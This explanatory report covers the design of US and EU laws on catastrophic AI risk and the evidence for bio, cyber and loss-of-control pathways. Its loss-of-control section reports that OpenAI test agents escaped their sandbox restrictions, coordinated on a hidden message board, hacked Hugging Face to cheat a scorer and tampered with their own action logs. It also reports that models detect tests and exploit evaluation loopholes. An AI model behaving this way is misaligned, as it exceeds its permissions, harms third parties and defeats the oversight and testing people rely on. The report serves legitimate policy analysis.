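# Designing laws on catastrophic AI risk: aiming at real dangers without needless burden

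## What laws on catastrophic AI risk are and how they came about

Laws on catastrophic AI risk set safety duties for the companies that train the most powerful AI models. They target rare, very large harms, such as a weapon that kills many people or a cyberattack on a power grid, and leave privacy, discrimination, deepfakes and most other questions about AI to other laws. The best-known early attempt in the United States was California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws of this kind, though the US Congress has not, and the European Union has begun to apply its own.

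### The basic terms

In these laws, a *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model (one that can write, program and answer questions across many subjects) whose training compute exceeded a legal threshold. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations the developer's computers perform while fitting the model to its data, and the usual threshold is 10^26 operations. SB 1047 defined a large computing cluster as one with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full speed, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so they would take longer.

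A *developer* trains a model, and a *deployer* puts a model to use, often one that somebody else trained. A bank is a deployer when it builds a customer-service assistant on a model it licenses. Frontier laws apply mainly to developers. The distinction is less clear when a company fine-tunes a finished model, meaning that it trains the model further on its own data. Drafters then have to decide how much extra training makes that company a developer too.

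A *safety framework* is a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It covers what the company tests for, which results would lead it to add safeguards or hold back a release, and who decides. The term in SB 1047 was "safety and security protocol"; in later statutes it is "frontier AI framework".

Lastly, a *statute* is a text that a legislature votes on, while a *regulation* is a binding rule that an agency writes afterwards under a power the statute gives it. SB 1047 had both. The legislature put the 10^26 figure in the statute and told a state body, the Government Operations Agency, to update it by regulation every year from 2027. If the agency missed its first deadline, the statutory figure stayed in force. (The European usage is different. The EU's AI Act is formally a "regulation", but the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it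 as legislation.)

### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, archived in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, along with some costly fine-tuned versions of them. In June 2024, no known model met these thresholds. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, estimated that the most advanced systems were at roughly a tenth of the compute threshold.

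Before training a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a protocol that included a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" (broadly, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage). Before release, the developer had to run those tests, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. The developer also had to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2026, submit a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, and report any safety incident to the state Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model,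 and had to be able to cut that customer off.

A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety risked a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's compute cost, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million.

Earlier versions of SB 1047 were stricter. Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, listed Wiener's late changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener dropped the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and moved its main tasks to the existing agency. He removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications. He also required developers to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in American injury law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable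 risk. Probably the largest concession was limiting civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it. A developer that skipped its tests without causing either would have paid no civil penalty, although the Attorney General could still have asked a court for an injunction.

Supporters argued mostly that regulation should not wait for harm to occur. The committee's analysis cited the Center for New American Security, a think tank, which said that regulation that waits for concrete harm will almost certainly come too late. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes Wiener as saying, "Let's just get out ahead of it." Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, backed him. The committee added that the cost would be modest, because the bill covered only very expensive models and required risk assessments similar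 to those developers already claimed to do. If so, the assessment rules would mainly have made voluntary promises enforceable.

The industry split over the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI (2024) said in its letter of opposition that it supported federal regulation. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* quotes the company's main complaint, that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, called the requirements premature and said they duplicated federal efforts (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according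 to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His reply did not address OpenAI's argument about who should legislate, but that argument has since weakened, because more than two years later the federal law OpenAI preferred does not exist.

The bill's supporters raised a more technical objection. Under the June version, the original developer remained responsible for copies of its model until somebody else had fine-tuned them with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the threshold for training a new model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that anyone could guarantee a model's safety after that much fine-tuning by others. According to OpenAI, a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens (fragments of words). By comparison,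 GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked figures that the committee treated with caution. The August amendments only partly addressed the objection, by limiting a developer's responsibility to critical harms that its own model had "caused or materially enabled".

The bill passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9 at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

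In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and cost alone. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, and that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored how people use a system, applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system whether or not the setting was high-risk or the data sensitive. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

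It is hard to see how one bill could have met all of these objections, since addressing the worry about small models would take a wider law and addressing the worry about basic functions would take a narrower one. The bill partly dealt with small models through the yearly update of the compute threshold, but the agency could not change the $100 million condition, so a cheap but dangerous model would have stayed outside the law until the legislature acted. The setting in which a model is used may matter less for catastrophic risk than in other areas of AI law, since a person who wants help with a weapon can ask an ordinary chat service.

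Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and wrote that a California-only law might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. He then sought advice from a group of researchers that included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill.

### The laws that followed

By then, the European Union had already passed its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must test them (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

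California's second attempt was SB 53, again by Wiener. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and all developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to the state. SB 53 omits the earlier bill's mandatory shutdown capability, yearly audit and ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It still uses compute to determine which developers it covers, despite the veto message. The bill's findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledge that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk, but leave that to "additional legislation". A 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that legislators also removed a provision allowing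 the Attorney General to change by regulation which developers the law covers.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As first introduced, the bill resembled SB 1047, with a detailed procedure for testing whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended text is closer to SB 53 and centres on transparency and incident reports, but it also lets an agency fill in details through rulemaking, without a new vote.

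Illinois has gone a step further than California with SB 315, under which outside audits of developers begin in 2028.

Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law from 2026, is a borderline case for this list because its requirements for frontier developers are narrower than those of the other three states. Governor Ned Lamont signed it even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

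### The federal position in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that states are still moving ahead with AI regulation without comprehensive federal legislation. The White House has worked to hold them back, and in December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

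At the federal level, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reported that month that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

Several proposals for binding rules are pending:

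- The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) introduced on 23 July 2026, would require published frameworks, audits and incident reports, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).
- The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) plans to push for, would oblige companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
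- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders (independent, Vermont) and Representative Greg Casar (Democrat, Texas), would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists.
- Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have been in talks about a Senate measure.
- Anthropic has put forward draft legislation of its own.

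The details of the Lieu and Sanders-Casar proposals come from a law firm's survey, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Unpassed bills will lapse when a new Congress convenes in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under Democratic majorities in both houses and a Republican president who can veto them. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act to leave stricter state laws in force, and may go ahead without Obernolte.

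Legislators drafting the next bill could do too little, or act only after the harm has happened. They could also pass rules that cost money without making the harm less likely. In 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared".

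## How a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and what has been measured

A legislator needs an account of how the harm would come about to tell whether a rule would be ineffective. A *risk pathway* gives this account as a chain of steps by which a model could contribute to a specified harm. Each step has a probability, given that the earlier steps have happened. For example, an attack with a biological weapon happens only if someone wants to carry it out, learns how to make the weapon, gets the materials and releases the result.

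### The parts of a pathway

People who argue about AI risk often conflate hazard, capability, access, intent and harm. A *hazard* is anything that could do damage, such as a virus or a badly secured power grid. A *capability* is something a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. *Access* covers both who can use the model and what the model itself can reach, such as the internet. *Intent* is a person's aim to do damage, and *harm* is the resulting deaths, injuries or losses. A model that can break into computers has a dangerous capability, but while it runs on an isolated machine that only its developer's staff can use, it has little access and is unlikely to cause harm.

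Damage can also occur without anybody intending it. To cover that case, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) separates a model's capability for extreme harm from its *propensity* to use that capability harmfully. The paper proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned (it pursues goals its developer did not intend). This rule of thumb is deliberately cautious because it treats misuse or misalignment as certain. It leaves out how hard the remaining steps are for people. Shevlane and colleagues note that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail when they try to cause harm on this scale.

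*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. It is the difference between two probabilities, so measuring it requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can greatly change the result. A new model might add a good deal of risk compared with a world that has search engines but no AI, and almost none compared with a world where rival models of similar ability are already on sale. A developer will tend to prefer the second baseline, which is reasonable for a decision about a single release. But small additions compound, so releases that each seem not worth stopping can together add substantial risk. If five successive releases each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10 percent, the total rise is 61 percent.

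The idea matters most for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, and whose safeguards users can often remove cheaply. Ball (2025) judged in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the benefits of frontier open-weight models probably outweighed their marginal risks, but added that this could change with later models.

### A worked example

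Take the four steps of the biological attack. The chance of an attack in a given year is

P(intent) × P(know-how, given intent) × P(materials, given both) × P(release, given all three).

The numbers below are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that some group seriously tries, a 5 percent chance that it acquires the know-how, a 20 percent chance that it then gets the materials, and a 50 percent chance that it then manages the release.

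| Case | Intent | Know-how | Materials | Release | Chance of an attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 10% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| A model raises success at know-how 1.4 times | 10% | 7% | 20% | 50% | about 1 in 1,430 |
| No model; suppliers stop 90% of those who would have got the materials | 10% | 5% | 2% | 50% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Both | 10% | 7% | 2% | 50% | about 1 in 14,300 |

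Multiplying one factor by 1.4 multiplies the whole product by 1.4. In this example, the model raises the risk from 5 in 10,000 a year to 7 in 10,000, so its marginal risk is 2 in 10,000 a year, and a law that removed the model's help entirely would reduce the risk by that amount. Blocking 90 percent at the materials step cuts the product tenfold, whatever the other factors are. With the model on the market, that block would reduce the yearly risk by 6.3 in 10,000. Once the block is in place, removing the model's help would reduce it by only 0.2 in 10,000.

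A rule's value therefore depends on which step it acts on and on what other rules already do. Screening orders for synthetic genes acts on the materials step. A developer's incident report acts on none of the four steps directly, so its value depends on what the government does with the information. Rules on models are not always the weaker choice. If a model raised the chance of success at the know-how step tenfold instead of 1.4 times, removing its help would prevent as much harm as blocking the materials.

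The simple multiplication is wrong when changing one step changes another. Attackers can adapt, and if half of the people a supplier turns away find another source, the 90 percent block leaves 55 percent of the original risk instead of 10 percent. A tool that makes success more likely may also tempt more people to try. And a model might help at several steps. A 1.4-fold gain at each of know-how, materials and release would multiply the risk by about 2.7.

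Multiplying average success rates causes a subtler error, which is to understate the risk from capable groups, the ones that matter most. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 50 percent of the time, while the other half succeed at each step 10 percent of the time. The average success rate is 30 percent per step, which suggests that 9 percent of attackers get through both. The correct figure is 13 percent, because the same skilled people tend to pass both steps.

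The wording of US frontier AI laws differs, but three pathways to catastrophe recur in them: help with biological, chemical and similar weapons; cyberattacks; and models that act outside their developer's control. Researchers have measured different parts of each pathway.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The most direct evidence on whether models help beginners in a laboratory comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chat services) and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus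 from its genetic sequence. The main measure was completion of the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Participants received goals and equipment but no instructions, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

Of the 77 people with LLMs, 4 completed the central tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent), so this result is no evidence that LLMs help.

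The trial is also poor evidence that LLMs don't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without LLMs and 40 percent with them, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They therefore ran a further analysis, not planned in advance, that pools all five tasks. It estimates that LLMs multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62. The same statistical model gives 1.32 for the central sequence as a whole, again with an interval that includes no effect. Other results also favored the people with LLMs. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. At the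 DNA task, however, the LLMs often gave wrong sequences and wrong reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

For a lawmaker, the trial's main limitation is that it covered only some of the steps. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and they did not ask participants to join the tasks into one continuous project. The 1.4 figure therefore applies only to practical know-how. The trial did not cover intent, obtaining materials, release or chemical weapons.

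The trial may overstate how much help the public could get, because its models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. It may also understate how much newer models help, because it used models from mid-2025 (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks). Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

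They also warn about written tests. LLMs score well on questions about laboratory protocols and virology, and Hong and colleagues cite 2026 documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in this connection. Such scores may overestimate how much a model helps somebody at a bench. An expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, which a beginner often can't. A high score in a developer's safety report is thus a reason to test further, and a weak basis for concluding that the know-how step has become easier. (Two funders, the industry-backed Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues consulted them on the design but gave them no authority over it.)

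### Cyberattack

Researchers can measure more of the chain for cyberattacks, because the whole attack happens on computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a *cyber range*, a practice network that a model can attack without harming anybody. The range, called "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

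AISI published results for a newer version of the model in May. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that this version also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that every earlier model had failed, in 3 of 10 attempts. TokenFeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design* reports that it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the corporate network, but this figure is less certain than the others because TokenFeed is a secondary source.

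With only ten attempts, a result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, and 6 in 10 with a rate of about 26 to 88 percent, so the apparent doubling could be partly luck. Still, a rapid rise is plausible because small improvements on each step compound over a long attack. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising a model's success rate on each step from 96.3 to 98.4 percent would raise its success rate on the whole attack from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10.

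The same arithmetic would help a defender, but AISI states that the range had no active security staff or defensive tools, and that a model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. If each step carried a 5 percent chance that somebody noticed and ended the attack, about 19 percent of otherwise successful attacks would survive all 32 steps, and a success rate of 30 percent would fall to about 6 percent. AISI is now building ranges with active defences.

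Taking over a network is also not enough to cause a catastrophe. The target has to be something whose failure kills people or costs a fortune, and the attacker has to turn control of computers into physical or financial damage. Cooling Tower comes closer to that last step than the corporate network does, although it too is a simulation. In *That Mythos moment*, the law firm Stephenson Harwood concluded that the model was a real advance in autonomous attack but not yet a push-button weapon.

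### Loss of control

In loss of control, a model takes harmful actions that nobody directed, and its developer fails to stop it in time. Until recently, the evidence came mainly from theory and small experiments. A large real-world case occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for much of the industry. An *agent* is a running copy of a model that works through a task with tools such as a command line.

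OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. Some got around both restrictions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI gave the three investigators six days on its premises.

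The apparent motive was to cheat on the test. Investigators can infer motives only from the reasoning text that models produce as they work, but these models produced a great deal of it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents soon had a way to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. Their reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got the answers, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the effort gained them nothing.

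The agents also recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but they went ahead. In small trials, some tampered with the records of their own actions. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer.

The damage was serious for a company but far below a catastrophe. OpenAI's technical report states that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. According to Elastic, a security software company that summarised Hugging Face's later findings, the only customer content the agents reached was test solutions in five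 datasets. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical report. He said that whenever an agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. The published accounts describe no deaths, injuries or physical damage.

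Detection is the more worrying part. OpenAI's technical report dates the first warning signs to May, when an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The break-in at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, the same day the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI connected the activity to the break-in the next day, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

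The model that did most of the work was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Shevlane and colleagues had written that a model's exposure to the outside world, and with it the risk, rises sharply at deployment. That is still true for misuse by customers, because they can't use a model until it is deployed. But the July incident shows that a rule that takes effect only at release may come too late to prevent a loss of control.

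OpenAI blamed much of the incident on training, which had reinforced some agents' habit of probing their surroundings and finding shortcuts by rewarding it. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and, according to CyberScoop, a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent a repeat as agents improve.

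OpenAI set the dates of the outside investigation, agreed its questions with the investigators, and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They had six days to cover over a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

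Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has acknowledged other test incidents in 2026, involving AISI and the testing company Irregular, which OpenAI describes as separate.

### Which pathway has the strongest evidence

The first way a model could contribute to a catastrophe is through a cyberattack. A government institute has tested models on long attacks, and AI agents have since broken into a working company that had its own security staff. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks for security professionals, argued that the operator's speed and autonomy were new in the July incident but its techniques were not, and that the remedies are old ones such as isolating systems and limiting credentials.

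Speed and autonomy let an attacker make more attempts, which raises the chance that one will succeed. Forlini reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face and that most of them failed. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and one that makes 5,000 has a more than 99 percent chance.

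Loss of control ranks second. The July incident shows that agents can act far outside their instructions, in large numbers and for days, without their developer noticing. It is much weaker evidence that such behaviour would end in a catastrophe. Sceptics can point out that OpenAI had switched safeguards off, set tasks that may have been impossible and trained the model in a way that rewarded cheating. On that view, the incident was a laboratory accident with identifiable causes. OpenAI maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not check that claim, and guardrails on public products offer little reassurance about the next internal test.

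The evidence is weakest for chemical weapons and next weakest for biological ones, where the best trial found no effect on its main measure. Beginners in that trial struggled whether or not they had AI, and they learned more from videos. But the trial was too small to exclude a substantial effect, and its models are more than a year old. Legislators may still have reason to put biological weapons first, because the possible harm is so large. In the worked example, the model added 2 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack. If an attack killed a million people, that increase would mean 200 more expected deaths a year.

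## How much evidence should come before a law

A legislator who wants to act on any of these pathways has to decide how much evidence is enough. The warning about acting too early or too late that California's committee quoted in 2025 comes from the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the research by 96 experts, which called this problem the *evidence dilemma*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns more strongly against haste, saying that early rules may be harmful as well as useless and may become entrenched. It attributes the dilemma to the fact that the best systems improve from month to month, while evidence about their effects takes longer to collect and a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into practice. The report does not recommend a particular policy.

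The case for waiting to legislate depends on four claims, all of which must hold: nobody has shown the harm, rules written without evidence miss their target, waiting brings the evidence, and waiting does little damage. If legislators would learn nothing by waiting, for instance, the lack of proof today would be no reason to wait.

### Has anyone shown the harm?

Opponents of SB 1047 relied heavily on the lack of proof. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that estimates of the risk from human-level AI mean little, because there are no past data to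 calibrate them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collected these statements to argue against them.

One reply is that observed harm is only one kind of evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), published in June 2025 by the group Newsom asked for advice after the veto, also counts simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies. It notes that people can reliably predict a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. Its more useful example is climate change, where researchers at ExxonMobil projected future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

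A clean record can also mislead. Casper and colleagues point to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because even if each launch had carried a 28 percent chance of disaster, nine in a row would still have gone well about one time in twenty.

These replies refute the claim that without victims there is no evidence, but they don't show that the predictions about AI are good. Climate modellers worked from well-tested physics and could check their projections against measured temperatures. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI model's test score relates to deaths. Writing a year before the Hugging Face break-in, Bommasani and colleagues conceded that experts interpreted the same partial evidence on AI-enabled attacks and loss of control very differently. Some thought the danger was decades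 away, while others thought harm to society at large could come within months.

### Do early rules miss their target?

Five days before Newsom's veto, seventeen researchers published the best-known case for putting evidence first. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) says that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". It warns that significant legislation might do more harm than good without a clear understanding of the risks. It cites the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in a 2023 order by President Joe Biden as examples of numbers without solid evidence behind them.

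Later developments support them on this point. Bengio and colleagues report that developers now get large improvements by letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. A threshold based only on training compute doesn't account for those improvements.

The 2024 paper's weakness is that it defines neither "highly committal" nor "high". A ban on releasing a model is surely highly committal, but a duty to report incidents may not be. Without definitions, the paper could be read as opposing nearly every frontier law or almost none.

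Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a required nutrition label is process. They argue that limited understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, because a badly aimed ban does real damage. But it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they help supply the missing understanding. If a legislature requires registration above a compute threshold and sets the threshold badly, some companies fill in unnecessary forms. Casper and colleagues call that burden practically negligible next to the risks.

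That seems right for registration, but less obviously so for an outside risk assessment, which they also class as process and which takes staff, time and access to confidential systems. On the more demanding duties, they reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do similar things. The committee that analysed SB 1047 made the same point, but neither they nor the committee address the cost to a new company that has made no such promises. Process rules can also be poorly targeted. For example, if an incident form covers the wrong events, filling it in costs money and the government learns little.

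The two kinds of rule can also work in sequence. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece written in the weeks after the veto, proposed that governments require tests of every model above a compute threshold but base any restrictions only on the results. Under that design, a badly placed threshold can cause an unnecessary test or a missed one, but it cannot by itself get a product banned.

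### Does waiting bring the evidence?

The companies that a law would regulate hold much of the evidence, and they have reasons not to share it or even write it down. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. According to Casper and colleagues, the company fixed the problem but never published the cause. They also cite ordinary legal advice to companies that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw may later help somebody sue, so a company that follows this advice produces less evidence the more dangerous its product is.

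Outsiders can supply only part of the missing evidence. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, so independent researchers can't repeat the work, and companies often use the most capable systems only internally. A 2024 index, cited in the California report by Bommasani and colleagues, scored 14 major developers on openness. They averaged 31 percent for information about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for information about their models' effects after release.

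Tobacco is the standard historical warning against waiting for more evidence. Studies in the early 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and the manufacturers' own research confirmed it. Yet they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and they supported research bodies that called for further study. The first federal rule, in 1966, required one mild sentence on the packet. Lawsuits eventually forced the companies to release their internal evidence, and the main settlement came in 1998. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that waiting may not reveal the evidence when one side holds it, though they say expressly that they don't attribute the same motives to AI companies.

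Casper and colleagues are more suspicious. They describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and they complain that five of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 paper had unlisted ties to companies. A note added later acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations. A policymaker would want to know about these ties, but they don't make the paper's argument any better or worse.

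Even candid companies may struggle to produce good evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Another year of the same tests may therefore be less informative than the previous one.

Still, some evidence arrives without a law. No law on frontier AI required the biology trial, the British cyber tests or Hugging Face's disclosure of the July break-in. But that evidence depended on funders choosing to pay for the trial, a foreign government choosing to build test ranges, and the victim of the break-in choosing to disclose it.

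### Is waiting cheap?

Bommasani and colleagues doubt that a legislature can wait without harm, because by next year it may no longer be able to do what it could have done this year. Their main example is the internet, whose designers built the early protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1976 an article in a computing journal documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and warned that most operating systems were too complex and disorganised to secure easily. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant only to count connected machines. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of all machines on the internet within a day. Morris was convicted, but the weaknesses remained, and by the time the internet had become a commercial network, its insecure foundations were hard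 to replace.

Climate policy provides a comparison of costs. The Stern Review, which the British government commissioned, estimated that unchecked climate change could cost 5 percent of GDP a year in the long run, and up to 20 percent if a wider range of damages is counted. It estimated that cutting emissions would cost about 1 percent.

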